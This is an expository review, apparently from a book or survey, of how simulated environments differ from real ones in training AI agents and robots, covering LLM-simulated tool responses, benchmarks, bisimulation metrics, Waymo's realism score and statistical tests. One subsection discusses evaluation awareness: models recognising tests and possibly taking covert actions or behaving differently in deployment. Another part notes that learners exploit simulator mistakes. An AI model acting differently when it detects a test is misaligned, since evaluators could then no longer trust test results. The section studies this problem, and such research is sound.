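None of this gain comes from a difference between environments. The learner and the expert worked on the same code with the same tools, so a command had the same effect whichever model issued it. The learner's problem is like that of the driver who brakes a quarter of a second late on the dry road. Corrections could also help if the tools changed, since the expert takes over in the learner's environment and can react to the new responses. But if the tool returned only the word "cancelled", the expert would have no reason to issue the missing refund.

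### Tool responses invented by a language model

Li, Inan and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, replaced the tools altogether with a language model. In their system, Simia, the model receives descriptions of the tools, the rules for the task and an example run, and generates the tools' responses. In one example, an agent requests a customer's details. The simulator has no customer database, so it copies the reservation number from the conversation and invents an address, a date of birth and a credit card.

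Simia starts from a small set of "seed" runs from executable environments. A language model discards seeds that are incomplete, illogical or badly formatted. GPT-5 or o4-mini then receives one seed at a time and writes a complete new run, including the user's requests, the agent's reasoning and calls, and the tools' responses. A program then repairs formatting errors and removes runs that call tools that don't exist. The program can't check whether the tools would actually have given the responses that the model wrote.

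Li and colleagues tested the trained agents on three benchmarks with executable tools. τ²-Bench covers airline and retail customer service, OfficeBench covers tasks across several office applications, and the AgentBench tasks cover shopping, web browsing and operating a computer. The table gives average scores for two small open models.

| Benchmark | Model | Before training | Trained on seed runs | Trained on Simia runs |
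|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Qwen2.5-7B | 14.7 | 30.4 | 40.1 |
| τ²-Bench | Qwen3-8B | 23.8 | 35.7 | 49.3 |
| OfficeBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 19.2 | 25.9 | 42.6 |
| OfficeBench | Qwen3-8B | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.0 |
| AgentBench | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 36.4 | 41.6 |
| AgentBench | Qwen3-8B | 32.8 | 40.6 | 42.6 |

A larger, 32-billion-parameter model rose from 36.9 to 58.9 on τ²-Bench, overtaking GPT-4o at 54.2. On the retail tasks it succeeded 61.7 per cent of the time, but it completed only 38.6 per cent of tasks in all three attempts.

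Simia's advantage over the seeds comes partly from quantity. The τ²-Bench agents trained on about 90,000 invented runs, compared with 5,000 seed runs, and the OfficeBench agents on 30,000, compared with 76. Li and colleagues found that an equal number of invented runs did about as well as the seeds on OfficeBench and AgentBench and better on τ²-Bench. This is good evidence that demonstrations don't need to come from working tools. But the expert changed along with the environment, because GPT-5 or o4-mini also wrote the agent's side of each invented run. Every invented run was also based on a run from an executable environment, so Simia extends such demonstrations rather than replacing them. The benchmarks are also simulations. On τ²-Bench, GPT-4.1 plays the customer and there is no real airline.

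Li and colleagues also used o4-mini as a simulator for reinforcement learning, where it supplied both the tool responses and the reward. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way scored 64.7 on OfficeBench tasks with two applications and 34.5 on tasks with three. Reinforcement learning with the benchmark's own tools gave lower scores, 60.8 and 28.6. Li and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with a case in which the benchmark's calendar returned a short, fixed error message, while the simulator's message said that a meeting overlapped with a lunch break. If that explanation is right, training worked better with the simulator because it didn't reproduce the benchmark's tools faithfully. One case can't establish this, and the two training environments may also have differed in how they assigned rewards.

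### How accurately language models predict state changes

Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, measured how faithful such simulators are. Each of their 400 questions gives a model the complete state of a small software environment, one tool call and the tool's source code. The model predicts the tool's response and lists every change to the state. Liu and colleagues obtain the correct answer by running the code. They then calculate two scores:

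Feedback Match = 1 if the predicted response is identical to the actual response, otherwise 0

Config Match = 1 if the predicted changes turn the starting state into exactly the actual final state, otherwise 0

Simia's simulator has a harder task in one respect, because it is given neither the state nor the code and must infer earlier changes from the conversation.

The table shows the range of Config Match scores for seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

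| State changes needed | Questions | Lowest to highest Config Match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100 |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72 |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28 |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36 |
| 4 | 50 | 6–30 |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4 |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8 |
| 7 to 12 | 50 | 4–28 |

The models almost always recognised when nothing would change. When something did change, even the best model predicted the new state correctly only 23 per cent of the time. Responses were much easier to predict than the new state. With five changes, GLM-5 predicted the response correctly 90 per cent of the time and the final state 2 per cent.

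The models often missed side effects. For example, a tool that checks a one-time password must update five fields, including a count of attempts and the time of verification. None of the seven models got all five right, and GPT-5.4 predicted no changes at all, but the other six gave the correct response. For four of the models, the response was correct in 50 to 64 per cent of failures on calls with at least three changes. An agent practising in such a simulator gets no sign of these errors. Some other errors were only in format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often returned an error message without its surrounding structure, which lowered its Feedback Match but not its Config Match.

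Exact matching makes the simulators look worse than they are. All seven models got the time of verification wrong, but that time comes from a clock they couldn't read. This may partly explain the sudden drop at five changes, which Liu and colleagues call the state-change cliff. A small model they trained for the task scored 40 per cent with four changes and 2 per cent with five, and one extra change seems too little to explain that. The number of changes is also a poor measure of difficulty, because several models did better with seven or more, mostly on repetitive updates such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. The scores also do not apply directly to Simia, because it used models that reason before they answer, while these seven answered without extended reasoning.

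Even so, an inaccurate simulator can produce useful demonstrations. An invented date of birth does no harm if the expert reacts sensibly to it, because cloning trains the learner on the expert's reaction, not on the date. The simulator does harm when it leaves out a consequence that the expert should have dealt with. If it returns "cancelled" and nothing in the invented conversation shows that the refund is missing, the expert ends the conversation, and the learner never sees the second call. Li and colleagues themselves warn that simulated responses may differ systematically from those in real deployments. Reinforcement learning is more vulnerable to this error than cloning, because the simulator also determines whether the agent succeeded.

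### Observation, action, transition and reward gaps

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap for a policy π as G(π) = ψ_sim(π) − ψ_real(π), where ψ is the same performance measure in each environment. It sorts the gap's causes by the part of the decision process that differs: what the agent observes, which actions it can take, how the environment responds, and what counts as success.

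The example they measured themselves concerns observation. When users wrote in Chinese instead of English, GPT-5 often chose the right tool but filled in its arguments in Chinese, which the tool couldn't process. In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) measured all four kinds by disturbing 199 short tool-calling tasks in 22 ways. The last three rows of the table give results for o4-mini, which got 70.9 per cent of the undisturbed tasks right. Each drop in its score is uncertain by about 7 percentage points.

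| Gap | Example | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The user writes in Chinese | GPT-5's error rate rises from 13.5 to 28.5 per cent |
| Action | The list contains a second tool with the same name or a similar function | Accuracy falls by 15.7 points |
| Transition | The first tool call returns an error, such as a timeout | Accuracy falls by 27.6 points |
| Reward | Tool names and descriptions give misleading hints about cost or speed | Accuracy falls by 32.6 points |

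The category doesn't determine the size of the loss. Typing errors and paraphrases are also observation gaps, but they lowered o4-mini's score by only 4.9 points, while the switch to Chinese raised the error rate of another model, Qwen3-Next-80B, from 5.5 to 46.5 per cent. The "reward" label is doubtful, because Zhou and colleagues changed what the agent reads about the tools and left the correct answer the same. A true reward gap would arise if training rewarded only correct answers but the agent's owner also had to pay for every call.

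Because the first call fails in every task, the transition figure measures how well an agent recovers from an error, not how much accuracy it would lose in live use. The scoring gives credit only for a correct new call, so an agent that stops after a refused login and tells the user scores zero, although that may be sensible.

Zhou and colleagues used the same test to compare versions of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B. After an error on the first tool call, the original model got about 37 per cent of tasks right, while a version with supervised training on 4,000 undisturbed examples got about 2 per cent right. The two were almost equal when no error occurred (61 and 60 per cent). A version trained by reinforcement learning on undisturbed data got 32 per cent right after the error. When the reinforcement-learning data included disturbed requests, tool lists and descriptions, but no tool errors,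 the model reached 41 per cent, apparently because it became more willing to try again. These results come from one small model, but they show that cloning from an environment that is too clean can remove an ability the learner already had, and that tests under the same clean conditions would not reveal the loss.

### Whether models can tell a test from real use

An agent may also detect which environment it is in. This ability helped in robot co-training, because the policy could choose different actions for the simulator and the real robot. But it makes simulator tests less reliable. If the agent can behave well in the simulator and differently in live use, a good test result no longer predicts what it will do.

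Most measurements concern whether models can distinguish evaluations from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple probe could tell the two kinds of prompt apart using the internal values of each of the six models tested. At the best layer of each model, the probe's AUROC was above 0.7. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a random evaluation prompt above a random prompt from ordinary use, and guessing gives 0.5. At 0.7, the probe ranks three in ten pairs in the wrong order, and choosing the best layer makes the result look stronger. The probe also shows only that the information is present in the model, which doesn't establish that the model uses it.

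Such results depend heavily on the choice of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) compares mathematics problems from the benchmark GSM8K with conversations from WildChat, a collection of user chats. A model could tell these apart by subject or layout without any notion of a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) addresses this by also collecting runs from actual deployment, to separate clues in the task from clues in the environment. A more realistic simulator can remove clues in the environment, but it can't remove clues in the task if nobody currently gives that kind of task to a deployed model, such as a high-stakes decision.

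Models sometimes say without prompting that they may be in a test. *Propensity Inference* (2026) used GPT-5 to search transcripts for such remarks, including suspicions that the environment was simulated. A manual check found that every positive for models other than Claude was false or ambiguous. Automated counts can therefore exaggerate how often models voice suspicion, and they also miss models that recognise a test without mentioning it.

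The evidence that models can recognise a test is stronger than the evidence that this changes their behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which leading models, when asked, distinguished evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts well above chance. In one of those studies, adding or removing reasoning about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, changing the models' awareness of a test had effects on their behaviour that varied in size and direction. A third, on open-weight reasoning models, found at most small effects on their answers.

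These studies did not examine whether agents trained on invented tool responses learn to recognise them. In Simia's example, the invented customer lives at 123 Main St, New York, a stock detail that such an agent might notice. If details like this appeared only in simulated runs, an agent trained on both simulated and live runs could learn to act differently whenever they appear.

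## What it means for two environments to be equivalent

Every simulator differs from reality somewhere, so calling the two equivalent means little without saying which differences matter. For example, it is harmless for a simulated customer to have an invented address, but a missing refund is a problem. Theorists have defined equivalence in several ways, and a simulator can meet one definition and fail another.

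### From identical dynamics to identical demonstrations

The strictest definition requires identical dynamics for every state and action. Almost no simulator meets it, because it covers even irrelevant details. For example, if the state in the braking example includes the colour of the road, and real asphalt fades with age while simulated asphalt stays black, the dynamics differ even though the car brakes identically in both environments.

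Under bisimulation, an idea from computer science, two environments can differ in this way and still be equivalent. Bisimulation sorts the states of both environments into groups. For any two states in the same group, each action must earn the same reward and lead to each group with the same probability. States with the same distance, speed and friction can share a group whatever the colour of the road, so the simulator with the black road is bisimilar to reality.

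Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a looser standard. Planning algorithms judge a policy π by repeating a calculation known as the Bellman update. It takes a function v that assigns a number to each state, and returns the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, a) + γ v(s′)]

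Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if every policy-function pair gives the same update in both. Suppose a braking car really stops 1 m or 9 m short of the obstacle, with equal probability, while the simulated car always stops 5 m short. If the function is the remaining gap in metres, both updates contain the same average, 5, so the simulator is value equivalent for this policy and function. It isn't bisimilar to reality if later rewards depend on the gap. Value equivalence also fails if we add a second function that equals 1 when the gap is under 2 m and 0 otherwise, because its average is 0.5 in reality and 0 in the simulator.

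Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies or functions can only shrink the class of equivalent models, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. For example, a car with 100 possible distances, 50 speeds and two actions has 5,000 states and about 50 million free transition probabilities. Identifying the whole model takes two suitable policies, to cover both actions, and 5,000 independent functions. Few uses need the whole model, and *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) presents the freedom to ignore irrelevant parts of the environment as an advantage of the principle. Grimm and colleagues also show that the model that best fits observed transitions may not be value equivalent, even when the same family of models contains one that is. A simulator tuned to predict recorded data as well as possible is therefore not always the best one for planning.

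The last definition requires only that the expert's policy produce the same trajectories in both environments. Suppose a programmer forgets to make the simulated obstacle solid. The expert always stops 4.5 m short, so the demonstrations look the same in the simulator as on the road. A learner that brakes too late, however, drives through the obstacle unharmed. The simulator passes for the expert's policy and fails value equivalence for any set of policies that includes late braking, provided one of the functions registers a crash. (The last two definitions aren't strictly ordered. For the expert's policy alone, matching whole trajectories is a stronger requirement than matching a few averages.)

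The method of imitation determines which definition is needed. A perfect clone needs only the last definition. A learner that practises in the simulator needs the simulator to be accurate for every policy it tries, including the poor early ones, and nobody can list these in advance. If the learner also optimises a reward, it will tend to find policies that exploit the simulator's mistakes, such as driving through the obstacle.

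### A distance between environments

Bisimulation gives a yes or a no, and a brake that fails once in a million stops is enough for a no. Ferns (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, replaced the verdict with a distance that varies smoothly with the transition probabilities. It compares states within one environment. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, analysed a version that compares a state s in one environment with a state s′ in another:

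d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R₁(s, a) − R₂(s′, a)| + γ W₁(P₁(· | s, a), P₂(· | s′, a); d) }

The first term is the difference in immediate reward. The second is the difference between the distributions over next states, measured by the same Wasserstein distance as in I2L, except that d itself defines how far probability must move from one state to another. Because d appears on both sides, the calculation starts with d = 0 for every pair of states and applies the formula repeatedly until the values converge.

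Tao and colleagues prove that this distance limits how much the optimal values can differ:

|V₁*(s) − V₂*(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′)

Here V* is the total discounted reward that the best policy earns from a state onwards.

The two-state car is small enough to work out by hand, with the same numbers as before: a safe distance earns 1, braking costs 0.2, γ is 0.9, and braking works every time on the dry road but half the time on the wet one. Let x be the distance between "safe" on the dry road and "safe" on the wet road. The rewards are equal, so only the second term counts. After braking, the dry-road car is safe. The wet-road car is safe with probability ½, at a distance of x, or too close with probability ½, at a distance of 1 + x, because the rewards then differ by 1 as well. (Driving on gives a smaller figure, so braking sets the maximum.) This gives

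x = 0.9 × [½x + ½(1 + x)] = 0.9x + 0.45

and so x = 4.5. The best policy on both roads is to brake, and from a safe distance it earns 8 on the dry road and 3.5 on the wet one. The difference is exactly 4.5, so in this case the limit couldn't be any tighter.

But the policy learned on the dry road is also the best one on the wet road. The metric reflects that the wet road is worse to drive on, even though the policy needs no correction. The relevant quantity for transfer is regret, the reward lost by using the transferred policy instead of the best one. If the policy was optimal in the first environment, Tao and colleagues' theorem limits its regret in the second to 2/(1 − γ) times the largest distance between corresponding states. The table applies this bound to three roads.

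| Chance that braking works | Distance from the dry road | Theorem's limit on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 18 | 0 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 90 | 0 |
| 10% | 8.1 | 162 | 1.1 |

Every policy in this example earns between −2 and 10, so a limit of 18 on the regret excludes nothing. The limit is this loose because of the factor 2/(1 − γ), which grows without bound as γ approaches 1. In *A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (2025), a longer version of the work, Tao and colleagues found that the regret never exceeded twice the largest distance in their randomly generated environments. That would give a limit of 9 for the 50 per cent brake, but they have no proof that the pattern always holds.

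The longer version also contains a test on a real wireless network, in which an agent divided transmission capacity among a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. Tao and colleagues recorded the network in operation and used the data to generate hundreds of candidate simulators. For each one, they estimated its distance from the real network, trained an agent in it, and ran the agent on the real network. Regret was the throughput lost relative to the best policy. Maximum regret rose roughly linearly with distance. A simpler measure, which compares only one-step probabilities and rewards, showed the same trend less clearly.

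This is good evidence that the metric can rank simulators before anyone trains in them, which the theorem alone didn't guarantee. It is weaker evidence that the metric would detect an unsuspected fault. The simulators all came from recordings of one network, so anything missing from the recordings was probably missing from every simulator. The estimate also ignores states with too few recordings. And the experimenters already knew the agent's goal, because throughput was the reward.

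### The missing reward

Computing the metric requires a reward, which an imitation learner usually lacks. Tao and colleagues' procedure uses records of the state, action, next state and reward in the real environment. If the reward is zero everywhere, the formula gives a distance of zero between any two environments. If equivalence instead requires agreement for every possible reward, any difference in next-state probabilities counts, because some reward would give a positive value to reaching one of the affected states. Only environments with identical dynamics would then be equivalent.

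An inferred reward doesn't break the circle. In the two-state example, the dry-road demonstrations leave the shaping potential k free, and the true reward has k = 0. Repeating the calculation for other values of k gives a distance between the two roads of

4.5 × |1 + k|

The distance doubles to 9 when k = 1 and is zero when k = −1. With k = −1, the reward is 0.8 for braking and 0.1 for driving on, wherever the car is. It is as if the driver enjoyed braking itself and didn't care whether the brakes worked. The same recordings are therefore consistent with the two roads being equivalent or arbitrarily far apart.

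The learner's sensors also can't be used to determine which differences matter. In the braking example, stopping depends on friction and not on the colour of the road, so a bisimulation that includes friction would discard colour. But a camera records only colour, and if wet roads look darker, that is the only warning a learner with a camera will get. A simulator that models friction perfectly but renders wet roads pale would pass a test on the underlying states and still teach this learner to ignore colour.

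### Why a list of features does not settle the matter

Engineers usually work around the missing reward by listing the features they expect to matter, such as friction, mass and sensor delay, and comparing the simulator with reality on each. But someone has to choose those features. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *What Went Wrong?* that the robot simulator robosuite has more than 400 adjustable parameters and that researchers typically pick a few by hand for each task. One group tuned sizes, positions and compliance for peg sorting and drawer opening, while another tuned mass, friction and bounciness for faster movements.

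Huang and colleagues' method, COMPASS, automates part of the choice. It runs the same policy in the simulator and on the real robot and measures how far apart the objects' paths are. It then varies the simulator's parameters, trains a network to predict the resulting gap, drops the parameters that appear to have no effect on it, and adjusts the others to shrink it. They tested COMPASS on a small air-hockey table, using a simulator with 64 parameters. A robot arm hits one puck into another, which must bounce off a wall and go around an obstacle. They report that the paths matched more closely and more shots succeeded than with earlier methods.

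COMPASS can select only from parameters the simulator already has. Huang and colleagues note that the simulator leaves out some dynamics, such as the uneven and partly random lift on the real table, where the pucks float on air from a fan under the centre. Tuning may then compensate by setting another parameter, such as friction, to a wrong value that fits the recorded shots but predicts other shots poorly. The experimenters still had to decide what to compare, and they chose the positions of the two pucks.

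With a human expert, the list can also have gaps because people use cues they don't report. A driver may slow down because the steering feels light or the tyres sound different, but afterwards mention only an obstacle ahead. An engineer who builds the simulator from that explanation will model the obstacle and leave out the cue the driver used. If the driver then demonstrates in this simulator, the missing cue changes the demonstrations too.

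Some features matter only in combination. Suppose worn tyres alone leave friction at 0.8 and a damp road alone lowers it to 0.7, but together they lower it to 0.4. From 20 m/s, the car stops in 25.5 m with worn tyres, 29.1 m on a damp road, and 51 m with both. The first two distances are within the expert's 30 m, so an engineer who checks one feature at a time will conclude that neither matters much. Even if robosuite had only 400 parameters, there would be 79,800 pairs to check and more than ten million sets of three.

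### Reasoning from where the environments may differ

Elias Bareinboim and Judea Pearl developed a theory of "transportability", which covers when a causal conclusion from one environment holds in another. Their 2012 paper *Transportability of Causal Effects* starts from a diagram of which variables influence which. The analyst marks each variable whose mechanism may differ between the two environments. Leaving a variable unmarked means claiming that it responds to its causes in the same way in both. An algorithm then either derives a formula for the effect of an action in the new environment or shows that the available data can't determine that effect.

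Suppose the only thing that may differ between two towns is how often the roads are wet. Let b be the braking point, w the condition of the road, and P* a probability in the new town. The notation do(b) means that somebody sets the braking point, which avoids confusing its effect with the driver's reasons for choosing it. Then

P*(crash | do(b)) = Σ_w P(crash | do(b), w) · P*(w)

In the old town, braking at 30 m never leads to a crash on a dry road and always does on a wet one. If roads are wet 10 per cent of the time there and 60 per cent of the time in the new town, the crash risk rises from 10 to 60 per cent. The analyst can calculate this from the new town's weather records without collecting driving data there. If the two towns may also use different asphalt, friction is marked as well, the formula no longer holds, and someone has to measure braking on the new surface. The formula also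 can't be used if the old data come only from dry days, because the crash risk on wet roads is then unknown.

Jalal Etesami and Philipp Geiger applied this kind of causal reasoning to imitation in their 2020 paper *Causal Transfer for Imitation Learning and Decision Making under Sensor-shift*. They distinguish what the expert perceives, what the recording equipment measures, and what the learner will perceive. Knowing the sensors' characteristics sometimes makes it possible to recover the expert's policy from imperfect recordings.

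For example, an expert always knows whether the road is wet, and brakes early if it is and late if it isn't. Half the roads are wet, and the recording camera mislabels one road in five. In the recordings, the expert brakes early on 80 per cent of the roads labelled wet and 20 per cent of those labelled dry. A clone trained on these labels would brake late on one wet road in five, even with a perfect sensor of its own. But if the error rate is known, the true rates of early braking, p_wet and p_dry, follow from two equations:

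0.8 p_wet + 0.2 p_dry = 0.8
0.2 p_wet + 0.8 p_dry = 0.2

The solution is p_wet = 1 and p_dry = 0, which is the expert's actual policy. If the camera were wrong half the time, the two equations would be identical and we couldn't recover the policy. The calculation also assumes that the camera's errors don't depend on how the expert brakes. If spray from hard braking causes camera errors, the answer is wrong.

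Both approaches depend on claims that the calculation can't check, so they can still fail if the environments differ in a way nobody suspected. But they make the engineer's task easier, because the claim that two towns have the same asphalt is much easier to defend than the claim that they are equivalent for driving.

### Waymo's realism score

A hand-chosen list of features for comparing simulated traffic with real traffic has been in public use since 2023, when the self-driving car company Waymo launched a competition for traffic simulators. Waymo's cars practise among simulated drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, and the competition ranks entries by how realistically these behave. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) describes the scoring. Each entry receives 1.1 seconds of recorded traffic and produces 32 versions of the next 8 seconds, with up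 to 128 road users. For each of the nine features on the list, the scoring program builds a histogram from the 32 versions and uses it to look up how probable the recorded behaviour is.

| Group | Features | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Motion | Speed, acceleration, turning speed, turning acceleration | 4/11 |
| Interaction | Distance to the nearest object, time to collision, collisions (double weight) | 4/11 |
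| Map | Distance to the road edge, leaving the road (double weight) | 3/11 |

Montali and colleagues set the weights of the score's features by hand. To promote safety, they doubled the weights for collisions and for leaving the road, so these two features make up about 36 per cent of the score. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, criticises the weighting as arbitrary and puts the two features' share at 50 per cent, which suggests that the weights have changed since.

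A score can only be judged against other scores from the same test. In the 2023 competition, an entry that copied the real recording 32 times scored 0.722, because the program pools each feature over time, which makes even the real recording only fairly probable. The best competitor scored 0.645, and random movement scored 0.155. In Cornelisse's test, which used a different set of recordings, the real recording scored 0.820 and a random policy scored 0.454. A score of 0.6 is therefore impressive in the first test but mediocre in the second.

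Scoring features separately can also hide wrong combinations. For example, a real driver might spend half the time driving at 5 m/s, 10 m behind the car ahead, and the other half at 20 m/s, 60 m behind it. A simulated driver who goes 20 m/s at 10 m and 5 m/s at 60 m produces exactly the same histograms of speed and distance. Scoring time to collision exposes this error, since at 10 m from a stationary car it is 2 seconds for the real driver and half a second for the simulated one, but this works only because someone thought to include a feature that combines speed and distance.

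Waymo has revised the list and its calculation several times. In December 2023 it corrected how the program computes collisions and road departures, which raised most entries' scores even though the entries had not changed. Waymo's *sim agents* page for 2024 lists smoother estimates of speed and acceleration. In 2025 Waymo added traffic-light violations, because for its first two years the score had no feature that directly penalised a simulated driver for running a red light.

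A high realism score doesn't imply safe driving either. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a model trained on 52 days of human driving with simulated drivers that learned mainly through self-play, driving among copies of themselves. The model trained on human data had the highest realism score, 0.755 against 0.725 for the better self-play version, but it collided more and completed fewer of its tasks. Whether that makes it the worse simulator depends on the use. Montali and colleagues point out that real traffic includes distracted drivers and crashes, so a simulator that filters out collisions can make a poor self-driving system look better than it is.

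Friction is not one of the nine features. Entrants submit positions and headings directly and don't have to model how a vehicle moves. The score could reveal that a simulated driver brakes unusually compared with the recorded traffic, but it gives almost no information about whether a car would stop on a wet road that isn't in the recordings.

### Verification and fitness for purpose

A longer list and better weights would improve such a score but could never prove a simulator correct. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz argued that no such proof is possible for models of natural systems. They were writing about models of things like groundwater, but the argument applies equally to roads. Verifying a model means establishing that it is true, which is possible only in a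 closed system such as a piece of mathematics. A natural system is open because some of its inputs are unknown and influences from outside the model can always affect it.

Agreement with observations doesn't prove that a simulator is equivalent to the real environment, because a false model can also make correct predictions. Two errors may cancel, as they did when a reward inferred with the wrong friction reproduced the expert's braking in the same faulty simulator. Several different models may fit the same data equally well. And a model that matched past data can fail when conditions change. Oreskes and colleagues accept that successful predictions support a model to some degree, but argue that no number of them can verify it.

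Those who reply to this argument usually accept most of it but question whether truth is the right standard. The philosopher Wendy Parker argues in her 2020 article *Model Evaluation* that evaluators should ask whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, given who will use it, how, and in what circumstances. A model can be false in many respects and still be adequate.

How accurate a simulator must be depends on its purpose. In the braking car example, the real friction is 0.8. A simulator used to test whether braking at 30 m avoids a collision gives the right answer if its friction is above 0.68, so the value can be up to 15 per cent too low. If it is used to test whether braking at 26 m is enough, its friction must be above 0.784, which is only 2 per cent below the real value. A simulator with friction of 0.7 is therefore adequate for the first test but not the second.

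A stated purpose also supplies much of what the demonstrations leave out. For example, "Decide which of these braking policies lead to a collision" specifies a set of policies and a function of the outcome (collision or no collision), which is what value equivalence is defined by. Someone can specify both without knowing everything the expert cared about, but they have to decide which outcomes count, because any outcome they leave out won't be checked.

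Oreskes and colleagues' objection still has some force against this weaker claim. Calling a simulator adequate is a prediction about runs that haven't happened yet, and an influence that nobody modelled can falsify it. But the claim is specific enough to test by running the named policies in both environments. The result covers only those policies under those conditions. If the learner later discovers a new way of braking, or the tyres wear down, someone has to run the test again.

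## Statistical tests for a difference between two environments

Running the same policy in a simulator and in reality produces two sets of records that never match exactly. Even on one road, a car that brakes ten times stops at ten slightly different points. A statistical test compares the mismatch with the variation that chance alone would produce. A test of the dynamics has to compare transitions, each consisting of a state s, an action a and the next state s′. Comparing only where the cars end up can't distinguish a change in how people drive from a change in the road.

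### Scoring real transitions with a model of the simulator

One method trains a network on simulated transitions to give the probability of every possible next state, P_sim(s′ | s, a). The analyst then averages −log P_sim(s′ | s, a) over recorded real transitions. A high average means that the simulator would rarely have produced what really happened.

For example, a car that brakes fully for a tenth of a second loses 0.78 m/s on the dry road and 0.39 m/s on the wet one. Suppose a network trained on the dry road predicts a loss of 0.78 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s. The wet-road transition is then 3.9 standard deviations from the prediction, which makes it about 2,000 times less probable than the predicted one.

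In *Predicting Sim-to-Real Transfer of RL Policies with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Zhang, Plappert and Zaremba (2020) used this score to predict how well a policy would work on a real robot hand. The hand had to turn a block to one target orientation after another until it dropped the block or completed 50 turns. For each policy, they trained a prediction network on the same simulated experience as the policy and scored the network on about 500 recordings from real hands. They then ran each policy 20 times on a real hand.

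| Training run | Policy | Days of training | Score (lower is better) | Average successful turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 0.74 | 80.7 | 1.55 |
| 1 | Second | 3.8 | 61.6 | 3.35 |
| 1 | Third | 5.4 | 59.4 | 3.95 |
| 2 | First | 4.3 | 58.6 | 3.75 |
| 2 | Second | 5.5 | 58.8 | 3.70 |
| 3 | First | 2.5 | 73.7 | 1.90 |
| 3 | Second | 5.2 | 59.0 | 3.15 |
| 3 | Third | 5.8 | 63.0 | 2.55 |

Policies with lower scores generally did better, and longer training doesn't fully explain this. In run 2, an extra day of training changed neither the score nor the performance. In run 3, the last policy had a higher score than the one before it and completed fewer turns. However, a difference in turns at least that large would appear by chance 43 per cent of the time if the two policies were equally good. The evidence for an improvement between the first two policies of run 1 is stronger, since the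 corresponding figure is 2.2 per cent.

The score seems better at coarse comparisons than at choosing between good policies. It correctly ranked three ways of setting up the simulator, whose policies averaged 2.5, 5.6 and 25 turns on the real hand. But two older policies with almost identical scores, 59.5 and 59.4, averaged 16.5 and 30.7 turns. Zhang and colleagues also ran one policy for a Rubik's cube task in eight deployments, on hands with different amounts of wear and calibration error. The scores correctly ranked the deployments, whose results ranged from 4.3 to 20.3 turns. Each score came from recordings of the deployment itself, so this is evidence that the method detects changes in the robot, not that it predicts performance in advance.

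A score of 59 has no meaning on its own. Averaged over many real transitions, the score approaches

H(P_real) + KL(P_real ‖ P_sim)

The first term, the entropy, measures the randomness of the real environment and would remain even if the simulator were perfect. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log P_real(s′ | s, a) − log P_sim(s′ | s, a) and measures the simulator's error. In practice, the network's own errors also add to the score. Isolating the simulator's error requires estimating P_real too, or at least the ratio of P_real to P_sim.

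### Separating the dynamics from the driver

A classifier can estimate this ratio without a model of either environment. The analyst pools real and simulated transitions and trains a network to tell them apart. But the network may rely on a difference unrelated to the physics. For example, if people brake more often in the simulator than on the road, it can identify simulated records by the braking alone, even when the simulated physics is perfect.

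Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, remove this clue with a second classifier. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a complete transition is real are

p(real | s, a, s′) / p(sim | s, a, s′) = [P_real(s′ | s, a) / P_sim(s′ | s, a)] × [p(real | s, a) / p(sim | s, a)]

The last factor is the odds before anyone sees the next state. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

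log [P_real(s′ | s, a) / P_sim(s′ | s, a)] = log [p(real | s, a, s′) / p(sim | s, a, s′)] − log [p(real | s, a) / p(sim | s, a)]

The first term on the right comes from a classifier given the whole transition, and the second from a classifier given only the state and action. Subtracting the second term removes everything that the first classifier could have learned from the car's state and the driver's action alone.

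Suppose that, in the two-state example, the simulator is the dry road, where braking always works, and reality is the wet one, where it works half the time. The data contain 900 simulated brakings, all of which end at a safe distance, and 100 real ones, of which 50 do. For transitions that end at a safe distance, the first classifier's log-odds are log(50/900) = −2.89 and the second's are log(100/900) = −2.20. The difference is −0.69, or log 0.5, which is correct because braking works half as often in reality. If the two roads were identical, both classifiers would give −2.20 and the difference would be zero, but a single classifier would still be right 90 per cent of the time by always answering "simulated".

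The other 50 real brakings leave the car too close, which never happens in the simulator, so the ratio for them is infinite. Eysenbach and colleagues assume that such cases don't occur, because they want to train a policy in the simulator, and the policy can't practise transitions that never happen there. One such transition is enough for an analyst who only wants to detect a difference.

Eysenbach and colleagues add the log ratio to the learner's reward, which penalises transitions that are more likely in the simulator than in reality. They tested this between pairs of simulators. When one joint of a robot arm was disabled in the target environment, the learner did considerably worse without the second classifier. In a gridworld, they swapped the effects of "up" and "down" in one state. Under random actions, the swap did not change how likely each next state was, so a classifier that ignored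 the action could not detect it. A method with such a classifier never succeeded, while theirs succeeded in 80 per cent of trials.

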